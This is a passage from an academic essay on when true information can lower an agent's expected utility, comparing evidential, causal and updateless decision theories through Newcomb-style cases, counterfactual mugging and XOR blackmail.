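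Berker and colleagues prove that a better memory never hurts a player who acts alone and follows her best available strategy, since she can still use every strategy she had before. It can hurt her if each of her choices is only the best response to her other choices. In one of their examples, she makes two moves, and going left both times is best. If she remembers her first move, she may expect to make a mistake after going left, so she starts by going right. She then never reaches the point where she expected the mistake, and never finds out whether she would have made it. Berker and colleagues regard this as a defect in the standard of rationality and propose stricter standards that exclude it.

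Forgetting helps only if other people know about it. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that makes a player forget chosen facts, which she takes in view of the other players. They apply it to the economist Kenneth Arrow's problem that a buyer won't pay for information until he has examined it, but then no longer needs to pay. If he can visibly commit to forgetting what he saw unless he buys it, the seller can safely let him look. People can't do this, but Schlegel and Sun think software agents could if they ran on secure hardware that let outsiders check which program was running and whether it had deleted the secret. They acknowledge that researchers have found ways to attack such hardware.

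### Whose knowledge does the harm?

A natural reply to all these cases is that a person's own knowledge never hurts her, and the harm comes from what other people know about her. Commenters on LessWrong made this reply in 2011 under Richard_Kennaway's *When is further research needed?*, which proves Good's result. One of them, gjm, described a clever blackmailer who will publish embarrassing pictures unless his victim pays, but only if he thinks the threat could have influenced her. As long as he knows that she hasn't heard of him, he won't bother. If she finds out about him and he knows it, she has to pay or he will publish the pictures. Finding out harms her only because he knows that she has found out. Another commenter, Perplexed, concluded that acquiring information is never bad in itself, though letting others acquire it can be.

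Neyman's theorem and the tables for Osborne's game both support this diagnosis. The diagnosis also explains why these cases don't contradict Good's theorem. The information wasn't free in the strict sense, because acquiring it changed what the available acts yield. In Osborne's game, L gives Player 2 only 0.2 instead of 2 once Player 1 believes that she is informed. The blackmail victim's option of not paying also gets worse when the blackmailer learns that she has heard his threat.

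But the reply is less helpful to someone deciding what to do. Another commenter, taw, objected that a blackmailer acts on his estimate of the chance that his victim knows, and he can make that estimate without seeing her find out. The same problem arises in Osborne's game if Player 2 can look at the state in secret. She gains by looking whatever Player 1 does, and he can work this out, so he will assume she has looked and choose T. She will then get 0.3. If she doesn't look, he can't know that, so he will still choose T and she will get only 0.2. Having the opportunity to look therefore hurts her, and before the game she should be willing to give up as much as 1.7 of her payoff to have someone remove that opportunity in front of him.

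Player 1 also cares about her knowledge only because it affects what she will do. If she could convince him that she would choose L whatever she learned, he would choose B and she would get 2, the same as if she were uninformed. She could do better with a policy of choosing L in state 1 and, in state 2, M most of the time and L otherwise. He would then expect L more than half the time, so B would still be his best choice, and she would get almost 2.5. Under that policy, learning the state would be worth nearly 0.5 to her instead of −1.7. What he knows about her would then help her, but only if he has good reason to believe that she will still choose L after learning that R would give her more.

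## Predictors who react to what you would do once informed

In Osborne's game, Player 1 has to guess what Player 2 would do with her information, but a reliable predictor doesn't need to guess. If he treats people differently according to how they would respond to a piece of news, an agent can lose because she is going to see the news and respond in a certain way. She can't avoid the loss by looking in secret, because the predictor isn't reacting to anything she reveals.

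Good's proof excludes such predictors with its sixth condition, which requires that what the agent observes doesn't depend on what she will do afterwards. Since the 1980s, evidential and causal decision theorists have argued against each other using cases that violate or nearly violate this condition.

### Where the proof breaks

Let π be the agent's policy, and π(e) the act it assigns to observation e. Let p_π(e) be the probability that someone with this policy observes e, and let V(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once she has observed e. Following the policy is then worth

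V(π) = Σₑ p_π(e) · V(π(e) | e).

Now compare two policies. One is to perform a single act, a, whatever she sees. The other, m, is to do whatever looks best after each observation, like the agent in Good's proof. For every e, V(m(e) | e) is at least as great as V(a | e), because a is one of the acts she could choose. Good's conclusion follows if p_m(e) and p_a(e) are equal, since both sums then give the observations the same weights. If the weights differ, the difference between the policies has two parts:

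V(m) − V(a) = Σₑ p_a(e) · [V(m(e) | e) − V(a | e)] + Σₑ [p_m(e) − p_a(e)] · V(m(e) | e).

The first sum is the gain Good identified, and it is never negative. The second measures how much her way of responding to observations improves or worsens the ones she is likely to make. It can be negative and large enough to outweigh the first. She may do better after every possible observation than if she had ignored it, and still do worse on average, because she now makes unfavourable observations more often.

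A correlation between the agent's act and the world isn't enough to cause this. The proof still works if we calculate V(a | e) evidentially, with credences conditional on both e and a, as long as her act is no evidence about what she will observe.

The set-up may seem circular, because what the agent sees depends on what she would do and what she does depends on what she sees, but every policy has at least one consistent set of probabilities if the predictor's response varies continuously with the chances of her acts. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. Suppose a predictor fills a box with a probability equal to the chance that she will take only that box, and she plans to take only that box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The box can't be certain to be full or certain to be empty, but a ½ probability of being full is consistent with her plan,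 because she will then take only that box half the time.

### Two transparent boxes and a blindfold

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if he predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise he left box B empty.

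Suppose she sees that box B is full. She can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only box B, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box once she knows its contents. If she sees that box B is empty, she takes both boxes for the same reason. The predictor foresees that she will take both boxes in either case, so she will probably find box B empty.

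Now suppose that she can wear a blindfold, and that the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it. An evidential agent then faces the ordinary Newcomb problem and takes only box B.

| | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindfolded, takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | 99% | $990,000 |
| Sighted, takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $11,000 |

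Seeing the boxes is therefore worth −$979,000 to her, and she should pay up to that much for the blindfold. This figure combines two effects. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 whatever she sees, in line with Good's theorem, but her chance of a full box falls by 98 percentage points, which lowers her expected winnings by $980,000.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows what happens if someone applies Good's formula to a similar case anyway. Suppose the agent expects to choose blindfolded and take one box, so she is 99% confident that box B is full. The formula gives a weight of 0.99 to the $1,001,000 she would get by looking and taking both boxes if B is full, and 0.01 to the $1,000 she would get if B is empty. Looking therefore appears to be worth $991,000, although people who look nearly always find box B empty.

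A causal agent gains nothing from the blindfold, because she would take both boxes while wearing it and the predictor would foresee this.

An evidential agent will pay to stay ignorant even after the predictor has acted. In Optional Newcomb, a case from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), box B is opaque and the predictor has already filled it or left it empty. The experimenters will tell the agent what it contains unless she pays them $1. Paying can't change the contents, but it is evidence that she will choose in ignorance and take one box, and therefore that the box is full, so she pays. She would rather keep the dollar and commit to taking one box whatever she learns, but she doesn't have that option.

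### The hitchhiker and the coin

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

The crucial news in this case is that she has reached the city. Once she knows that, neither theory tells her to pay. Paying won't cause her any benefit, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. She can foresee that she would refuse, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind 99 times out of 100. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

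Suppose instead that, before the driver decides, she could sign an order in the desert that transfers the $1,000 to him if she arrives. Her expected loss would then be 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Waiting to decide until she knows she is safe raises her expected loss by $979,010, so both an evidential and a causal agent would sign.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's choice in the city has the same structure as the choice of whether to take one or both of two full boxes. In each case, someone has already given the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 because he expected her to give up $1,000 once she received it. Yet some philosophers think she should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the visible $1,000 may sway these philosophers in the box case, and that the thought of betraying a rescuer may sway them in the hitchhiker case.

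Counterfactual mugging is a more extreme example, because the agent has to pay without having received anything. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000 only if he predicted that she would have paid on heads. Suppose he is always right. Someone who would pay can expect ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and someone who would refuse gets nothing. But an agent who has seen the coin land heads will refuse on either theory, because she could have won the $1,000 only if it had landed tails. Seeing the coin before she decides therefore lowers her expected winnings by $450, so she should be willing to pay up to that amount to commit beforehand to handing over the $100.

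The chance of heads is ½ whatever she would do, so Good's proof fails at a slightly different step in this case. The bettor on Red Rum could pick the best cell in each column of her table without affecting the other columns. Here, refusing to pay is the best response to heads, but it removes $1,000 from the column for tails. The sixth condition therefore has to exclude both influence on the probabilities of the observations and cases where her response to one observation affects what she gets after another.

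A causal agent is harmed in these cases because she chooses after the predictor has acted, not because she learns something true. Suppose the driver has already decided, and the hitchhiker is too delirious to tell whether she is in the city or still in the desert. Someone asks whether she will pay if she turns out to be in the city. An evidential agent agrees, because agreeing is evidence that the driver trusted her. A causal agent refuses, just as she would if she knew where she was. Ignorance helps her only if she can also commit to paying before the driver decides.

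### A letter from an honest blackmailer

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that harms only evidential agents. A researcher tries to extract $100 million from an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the case with a homeowner and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two".

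A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she wouldn't. The letter explains all this.

By EDT, she should pay. Given that she has received the letter and pays, she can be certain that she has no termites. Given that she has received it and refuses, she can be certain that she does. So paying looks like the difference between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. But paying can't remove termites. It only affects which letters she gets, as the following table shows for a prior credence of 10% in termites:

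| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

Before any letter arrives, an evidential agent can work out that she would pay. She should therefore be willing to pay someone up to $900 to throw away her mail unopened, as long as the predictor knows about the arrangement. A causal agent can safely open the letter, because she will refuse to pay. She may even benefit from reading it, since a letter sent to her means that the house has termites and she should call an exterminator.

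Defenders of EDT often reply to cases like this that a self-aware agent already knows what she is inclined to do, so her act gives her no further evidence about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the homeowner still pays, even if she understands herself perfectly and knows that she is about to pay, because the letter and her payment together still imply that the house is sound.

The next table compares the four cases. For a causal agent, the value of the news depends on whether the agent would otherwise choose before or after the predictor or driver acts.

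| The news | Value to an evidential agent | Value to a causal agent who could otherwise choose only after the prediction | Value to a causal agent who could otherwise choose before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What box B holds | −$979,000 | $0 | −$979,000 |
| That she has reached the city | −$979,010 | $0 | −$979,010 |
| How the coin landed | −$450 | $0 | −$450 |
| The blackmailer's letter | −$900 | $0 | $0 |

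### Rain and Middle Knowledge

The middle column might suggest that news never harms a causal agent once the predictions are in. Schwarz gives two counterexamples.

In the first, called Rain, the agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if he expected her to look, or $2 in the white box if he expected her not to. The other box is empty. She is 50% confident that he expected her to look.

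If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth ½ × $2 = $1 by her present credences. If she looks, she will become confident that he expected her to look, and she will take the black box, which is worth only ½ × $1 = $0.50 by her present credences. A causal agent evaluates looking by these credences because looking can't change what is in the boxes. She should therefore pay up to 50 cents not to find out whether it is raining.

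The weather has nothing to do with the boxes. Her credence that the dollar is in the black box is now ½, but she knows that if she looks, it will be close to 1 whether she sees rain or sun, because she will also learn that she looked. Good's formula leaves this out by treating the weather as the only thing she learns.

In the second case, Middle Knowledge, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence about their contents, and has put $1 in that box. Someone else saw where the dollar went and offers the agent a note that names the box. She is 90% confident that the note is accurate. If she doesn't read it, she can expect to get the dollar, because whichever box she takes will be the one the psychologist predicted. If she reads it, she will take the box it names, for an expected $0.90. Reading the note lowers her expected winnings by $0.10.

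Good's formula undervalues the uninformed choice here. A causal agent who doesn't yet know which box she will take may think the dollar is equally likely to be in either, so each box is worth $0.50 to her. The formula then values choosing without the note at $0.50, although she can foresee that she would get $1. She could avoid the loss by settling on a box before she reads the note and taking it whatever the note says.

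An evidential agent would also refuse to look in both cases. If the predictor in Rain is right 99% of the time, she expects $1.98 if she doesn't look and $0.99 if she does. So the two cases don't favor EDT, but they show that CDT has the problem too.

Some causal decision theorists also require an act to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks at least as good as the alternatives on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. This makes Rain less troubling. If she looks, the dollar is almost certainly in the black box, so looking and taking that box is better than not looking and taking the white one. Looking is therefore permissible. But not looking is also ratifiable, because if she doesn't look, there is almost certainly $2 in the white box. The requirement doesn't help with Middle Knowledge, because even supposing that she reads the note, she would have been surer of the dollar without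 it.

### The dispute between EDT and CDT

The value of information became an argument against EDT before anyone had shown that CDT had a similar problem. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers the agent a free peek into the opaque box and warns her that his predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential agent will refuse, because she knows that she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both would be evidence that the opaque box was empty.

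Skyrms then argues that Good's theorem does hold for CDT. He starts with Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version, in which the agent weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional: if she performed this act, that outcome would follow. A state of the world can then be a set of these conditionals that settles what each available act would lead to. This makes the theory a reformulation of Savage's, so Good's proof carries over. Skyrms extends the result to cases where an act only fixes the chances of its outcomes, provided that the news is free and the agent learns nothing from it except which state she is in. Schwarz finds this argument "hand-wavy" and thinks his counterexamples suggest that it is fallacious. The proviso is the weak point in Rain, because the agent also learns something about herself by looking at the weather.

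Skyrms also uses the value of information against a popular defence of EDT. Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its best-known formulation, proposed that evidential agents should choose only ratifiable acts. The hope was that someone about to take one box would take her own decision into account, recalculate, and see that she should take both. Skyrms doubts that recalculating would lead her to this conclusion. Even if it did, she would first have to decide whether to take the extra information into account. EDT may imply that she will be worse off if she does, in which case the requirement conflicts with the theory it is meant to defend.

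Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turned the complaint about EDT into a general principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. If an agent will only conditionalize on new evidence, her present estimate of how desirable an option is should equal the average of her possible later estimates. To support this, Arntzenius imagines a friend who shares the agent's credences and aims but knows more. The friend is not allowed to tell her what he knows, but can advise her what to do. Arntzenius argues that she should follow this advice, and should defer in the same way to her better-informed future self.

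In Arntzenius's example, Mary faces an opaque box that holds $10 or nothing and another box that holds $1. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone carries it out, she sees what the boxes contain, and by then she is no longer quite sure what she typed. If the opaque box is empty, taking both gets her $1 instead of nothing, and if it is full, taking both gets her $11 instead of $10. So she knows in advance that she will soon wish she had chosen both.

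Suppose Mary initially thinks she is equally likely to make either choice, so her credence that the opaque box is full is ½. Her credence that it is full conditional on taking one box is 0.9. Once she sees inside, her choice provides no further evidence, so either both credences become 1 or both become 0. Each therefore averages ½, which matches her present unconditional credence but not her present conditional one. On average, she will later value one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. CDT gives those values from the start because it uses unconditional credences about what her acts would cause.

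This result doesn't protect a causal agent in Rain, because she can satisfy Arntzenius's principle and still have a reason not to look. If the predictor is almost perfect, she will value the white box at nearly $0 after looking and nearly $2 after not looking. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, the average is $1, which is what the white box is worth to her now. The principle only prevents her from expecting, overall, to change her mind in a particular direction, so she can still choose which change of mind to have by deciding whether to look.

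Schwarz accepts the argument about the friend, and in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* he considers a reply by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. Suppose a soldier can spend his money on armour or on alcohol before tomorrow's battle. He should obviously buy the armour. A time traveller then offers to tell him whether he will survive. Ahmed argues that the armour is a waste of money if the soldier will die and unnecessary if he will live. Either way, the soldier would choose the alcohol if he were better informed, even though he should buy the armour while uninformed.

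Schwarz doesn't think this refutes the principle. A soldier who hears that he will die and plans to go without armour should think it quite likely that he will die from a blow that armour would have stopped, so he can hardly be content with his plan. Schwarz expects Ahmed's reasoning to convince mostly people who already favour taking one box. If he is right, the example can't settle the dispute about Newcomb's problem.

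Isaacs and Levinstein think that critics of EDT have relied on the wrong examples. In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis accused the theory of commending "the ostrich as rational", because people who follow it manage the news they receive instead of trying to change the world. But the evidential agent in Optional Newcomb pays a dollar to stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is bad, so she isn't simply hiding from bad news. Paying is sensible if she can't prevent the choice more cheaply.

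They offer a case with no such excuse. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. He will see a light twice. Each time, the light has a 90% chance of matching the coin, with green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin, and then the kidnappers erase his memory. John sees a red light and is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees one. His credence that he will be tortured is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and lower if he does, because this might be the second round and the first light might have been green. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying only makes the light less informative and no later decision depends on it.

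John's case is a purer example of paying to avoid information, and it needs no outside predictor. But it relies on a disputed view about how someone should revise his credences when he doesn't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on a rival view, paying doesn't lower John's credence, so EDT wouldn't recommend paying. XOR blackmail doesn't depend on the disputed view, so it is the more secure objection to EDT, though it requires an unusually capable predictor.

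Patrick Maher's 1990 paper, *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*, had already weakened the claim that CDT is better in this respect. It concerns acts that are evidence for something they don't tend to cause, such as looking out of the window in Rain. Maher shows that CDT may advise an agent against a free observation if she knows she will later choose by CDT, but never if she can control her future choices. In Rain, an agent with that control could look at the weather and still take the white box. By her present credences, that plan is worth $1, the same as not looking. An evidential agent with the same control could do without the blindfold, because she could look at two full boxes and still leave the $1,000 behind.

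## The updateless answer: choosing a policy before learning

An agent usually has to prepare in advance to control her future choices, and she may get no warning that she will need to. Updateless decision theory (UDT) requires no preparation. After observing something, an agent following UDT works out which policy had the highest expected utility under her prior, then does what that policy prescribes for her observation. The hitchhiker who has reached the city pays the driver even if she made no plan in the desert, because "pay on arrival" was the best policy given her credences in the desert.

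### Where the theory comes from

UDT grew out of discussions on the forum LessWrong in 2009. That March, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, which presents the problem of the predictor and the coin with a prize of $10,000 instead of $1,000. With that prize, being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Nesov noted that an agent who knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. In the story, though, she first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so only her own way of deciding can make her pay. Nesov left readers to judge whether someone who pays for a purely counterfactual benefit is "winning".

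That August the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory on which she should pay. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers an artificial intelligence whose decision algorithm, S, receives a string X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and returns a decision, Y. If S returned Y on X, anything that runs S or a logically equivalent algorithm on X would also get Y. An accurate predictor might run such an algorithm. Dai represents the world as a program that runs S at certain points, and assigns probabilities to the programs the world might be. S should return the output with the highest expected utility across all of them.

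In the coin problem, the world runs S if the predictor asks for money, and runs the predictor's model of S if the coin lands the other way. S's answer to the request for $100 therefore affects both cases, and S takes both into account. It never sets the probability of the other case to zero, even though its input includes how the coin landed.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes two ideas behind Dai's theory. The first is that an agent should choose policies instead of acts, and the second is that a choice has logical consequences as well as causal ones. An agent who accepted only the first idea might still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because she could rank policies by their causal effects and regard the prediction as already fixed.

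In Dai's original version, S looked for the best output for the single input it had received. In early 2010 Dai found an apparent counterexample and revised the theory so that S chooses a whole policy. *UDT1.01* (2024), which reviews the theory's history, compares an agent's possible observations to players on a team. Even players who all want the same thing can settle on a combination of moves that no single player can improve but that is worse than another combination.

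For example, suppose a predictor will show an agent either a red or a blue light and ask her to press a button. He pays $10 if she would press the left button for both colours, $4 if she would press the right button for both, and nothing otherwise. If she expects that she would press right on seeing blue, pressing right is also her best response to red, and she gets $4. An agent who can't see colours has to press the same button whatever the colour, so she presses left and gets $10. Seeing the colour costs the first agent $6, even though she judges each act by her prior. If she chose a whole policy instead, she would choose to press left for both colours and get $10.

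McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised version as a two-step procedure. The agent first calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

for every policy f, where E ranges over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent follows f. This step uses no observations at all. Let f* be the policy with the highest value. When the agent receives input X, she does f*(X), and she never has to calculate an expected utility again.

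The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached almost the same rule from a different problem. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the second ¼, and so on, but she will lose 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she does better by accepting the one on offer. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would keep nearly all the benefit and avoid the penalty.

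Three philosophers who discussed this case concluded that Eve's theory of choice is sound and that she merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this amounts to saying she would be fine in some other situation. She can avoid the loss in this one by following the rule that she should do whatever she would have bound herself to do. Meacham calls this "cohesive" decision theory. It ranks complete strategies by the agent's initial credences and utilities, and has causal and evidential versions. The agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. She may never have made a plan, unlike a resolute chooser, who keeps to one she has made.

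### What an updateless agent does with news

An updateless agent still learns from what she observes. The bettor at the horse race who follows the policy "A if rain, B if sun" has to read the forecast to know which horse to back. *UDT1.01* says "Observations are for locating yourself", meaning that the agent uses them to find which part of her policy to carry out. Her credences may also change with the evidence, and Meacham explicitly lets a strategy assign different acts to different current credences. But the agent doesn't use her new credences to rank the policies again.

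Under Good's premises this makes no difference to what she does. The expected utility of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₑ Σₕ p(h & e) · u(π(e), h).

The terms for each observation e involve only the act π(e), so she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. As in Good's proof, the act that is best by p(h & e) is also best by p(h | e), so the best policy prescribes what an agent who conditionalizes would do.

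Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states a probability that the next ball will be red, and is scored by a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The policy with the best average score across all possible draw orders is to state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball, S therefore lowers its forecast from 1/2 to 4/9, although its algorithm has no step for conditionalizing.

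The two kinds of agent choose differently when an observation depends on what the agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for FDT and the transparent boxes. An agent who sees two full boxes compares two suppositions about what her decision procedure does when it receives the input "full", instead of setting the probability of a full box to 1 and comparing her acts. Each supposition affects the predictor's forecast as well as her own act. If the procedure takes one box, box B is 99% likely to be full. In the remaining 1% of cases she finds it empty and takes both boxes for $1,000. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If the procedure takes both boxes, her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B, even though she can see that both boxes are full.

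This version of FDT compares acts one input at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, and that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

### Why the best policy can't lose by looking

Let U(a) be the expected utility, by the prior, of performing act a without looking, and let a* be the act with the highest U. Let V(π) be the expected utility, again by the prior, of looking and then following policy π. One of the policies open to an agent who looks is to perform a* whatever she sees. Suppose this constant policy is worth as much as performing a* without looking. Then

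max_π V(π) ≥ V(always a*) = U(a*).

The left side is what looking is worth to an updateless agent, and the right side is what not looking is worth. The value of information is the difference, so it can't be negative. It is positive whenever some non-constant policy beats every constant one. For example, an updateless agent would pay up to $10 to see the transparent boxes. If she were blindfolded, she would take one box and expect $990,000.

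The proof allows the probabilities of observations to depend on the policy, because V(π) already includes how a policy affects what the agent is likely to see. It also covers cases like the coin toss, where the agent's response to one observation affects her payoff after another. The proof doesn't require expected utility. It works with any ranking of policies that ranks the constant policy equal to the uninformed act, so the result extends to agents who are averse to risk or whose credences are ranges.

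The proof is short because its main assumption is part of the theory. Good had to show that an agent who does what looks best after each observation ends up following the best policy. An updateless agent follows the best policy by definition, so "you can always ignore it" is a sound argument in her case. The proof doesn't settle whether it is rational to be such an agent.

### The argument from the value of information

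Yudkowsky and Soares use this immunity as an argument for their theory. They call it a commonplace of economics that a fully rational agent should "never expect receiving new information to make her ...". They find it alarming that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the transparent boxes. In their view, information is a tool, and an agent who expects some of it to be false or misleading can leave that part out of her decision. They say a functional decision theorist never gives information negative value because she always acts as she would have committed herself to act.

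The claim that true information can't harm a rational agent is too strong. Economists have known since Hirshleifer that news can hurt people who would otherwise have shared a risk. Good's theorem also doesn't apply to the transparent-box problem, so an evidential agent who wants a blindfold there isn't violating the theorem. The remaining objection is the intuition that a rational agent shouldn't need a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this intuition has force because agents who don't need blindfolds end up with more utility. They write that they would plausibly endorse blinding oneself if it were an important way of getting more utility. A causal decision theorist who thinks the predictor simply rewards irrationality will therefore find little new in the argument.

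Yudkowsky restated the view in 2024, in reply to the charge that updateless agents are afraid of information. He described learning as reacting to news as one's past self would have wanted, and concluded that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, unless she meets someone perverse enough to punish her for having learned something.

Another defender of UDT drew a practical rule from the same idea. An agent who is afraid to learn something true must expect to mishandle it, and she can calculate which observation she would mishandle. She should correct her policy for that observation instead of avoiding the information. At worst, she can do what she would have done without it. This is good advice if she can change her policy, but she still has to decide in advance which information her acts should depend on, and she may decide badly.

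### Reaching the same policy by ordinary updating

Some philosophers have tried to get the same results from a causal agent who updates, by appealing to her uncertainty about where she is. Suppose the predictor in the coin problem makes his forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent whenever the coin lands tails, and in the simulation he tells her it landed heads. An agent who hears "heads" then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she thinks the two are equally likely and cares only about the real agent's money, paying causes a $1,000 gain if she is simulated and a $100 loss if she is real. Paying is then worth $450 in expectation, as it was before the toss, so she pays.

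This works for the coin but not in general. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines theories of self-locating belief, which are rules for how confident an agent should be that she is one particular copy of herself rather than another. It proves that in some simple decision problems only one policy is best in advance, and a causal agent wouldn't follow it under any such theory that meets certain conditions. For each more permissive theory, there are problems in which a causal agent would find acceptable any policy that gives all her acts some chance, even though some of these policies are worth more than others. UDT avoids both difficulties because it ranks the policies directly.

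### What the guarantee depends on

The equality in the proof holds only if looking doesn't change the value of the constant policy. Once the passenger has heard how a play ends, no policy can restore the suspense, so UDT doesn't help her. Looking can make an updateless agent worse off by at most the amount it reduces the value of her best constant policy.

Punishing people for knowing something creates the same problem, but punishing them for what they might do with the knowledge doesn't always. The two doctors who refused to certify that Stalin's wife had died of appendicitis knew something the authorities wanted to hide. A policy of silence might have protected them if the authorities feared only that they would talk and could recognize the policy, but no policy would have helped if the authorities wanted nobody alive to know.

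The agent must also be able to carry out the policy. Ann worries that after seeing one coin flip she will commit the gambler's fallacy and bet on the next. A policy of declining the bet whatever the first flip shows would protect her, but if she thinks the fallacy might make her abandon that policy, she still has a reason not to look. Meacham concedes that a cohesive theory can be a bad guide for people like Ann. Under such a theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar even though she believes she would probably start drinking there, because the best plan is to go and stay sober.

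Even an agent with perfect self-control may be unable to find the best policy. *UDT1.01* gives a formula for how quickly the number of policies grows. If an agent acts ten times, choosing between two acts each time and making one of two possible observations after each act but the last, she has 1,023 situations to plan for and about 10³⁰⁸ policies to compare.

Harm here means lower expected utility according to the prior, so the guarantee depends on which credences count as the prior. In Nesov's story, the agent first hears of the deal after the toss. If her prior were the credences she had at that moment, she would refuse. She should pay only if we evaluate her policy by credences that don't yet include how the coin landed. Meacham considers using the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds that choice arbitrary. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence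 at all, and he also mentions those of an ideal subject in her position. For agents who no longer know what their initial credences were, he offers a version that averages over what they might have been.

A prior that goes back far enough also has to cover predictors the agent hasn't met. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, who rewards people if they would have refused to pay the first. Suppose his reward is $1,000, the same as the first predictor's prize, and the agent's prior probability of meeting him instead of the first is p. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $450, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $1,000. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. If p was higher than that, the agent should refuse to pay the first predictor even after meeting him.

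Finally, she has to be right about how other people will respond to her policy. If she is wrong, looking may still seem harmless by her own prior, but she will do worse than she expects. Suppose one of the two farmers decides to share her harvest if she gets one, because she is sure that the other farmer has the same policy. If he keeps whatever he grows, her average utility is ½ × √50 + ½ × 0, or about 3.54. She would have averaged 5 by keeping her own harvest.

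### Which cases the policy repairs

The next table applies the proof to the earlier cases. The second column gives the value of the news to an agent who chooses afresh after learning it, under whichever standard theory makes the news most harmful. The third gives its value to an updateless agent who also treats predictions as depending on her policy.

| Case | Choosing afresh | Updateless | Best policy |
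|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | −$979,000 | $10 | One box if B is full, both if it is empty |
| Hitchhiker | −$979,010 | $0 | Pay on arrival |
| Coin toss (counterfactual mugging) | −$450 | $0 | Pay on heads |
| XOR blackmail | −$900 | $0 | Refuse to pay |
| Middle Knowledge | −$0.10 | $0 | Take the same box whatever the note says |
| Unmarked clock | −$0.60 | $0 | Buy neither bet |
| Risk-averse bettor | −$1.50 | $0 | Take the $50 whatever the result |
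| Rain | −$0.99 | −$0.99 | Don't look |
| Spoiled mystery | Negative | Negative | Don't listen |
| Osborne's game | −1.7 | Nearly 0.5 if Player 1 can foresee her policy, otherwise −1.7 | L in state 1, mostly M in state 2, if he can foresee it |
| Two farmers | −2.07 | 0 if each can foresee the other's policy, otherwise −2.07 | Share with a farmer who would have shared |

In the first four cases, the policy works by affecting what the agent is likely to see or what she gets if things turn out differently. Being willing to pay makes the hitchhiker more likely to reach the city. The homeowner's policy of refusing to pay lowers her chance of getting a letter from 90% to 10%. That policy doesn't save her house, so the letter is worth nothing to her unless it prompts her to call an exterminator.

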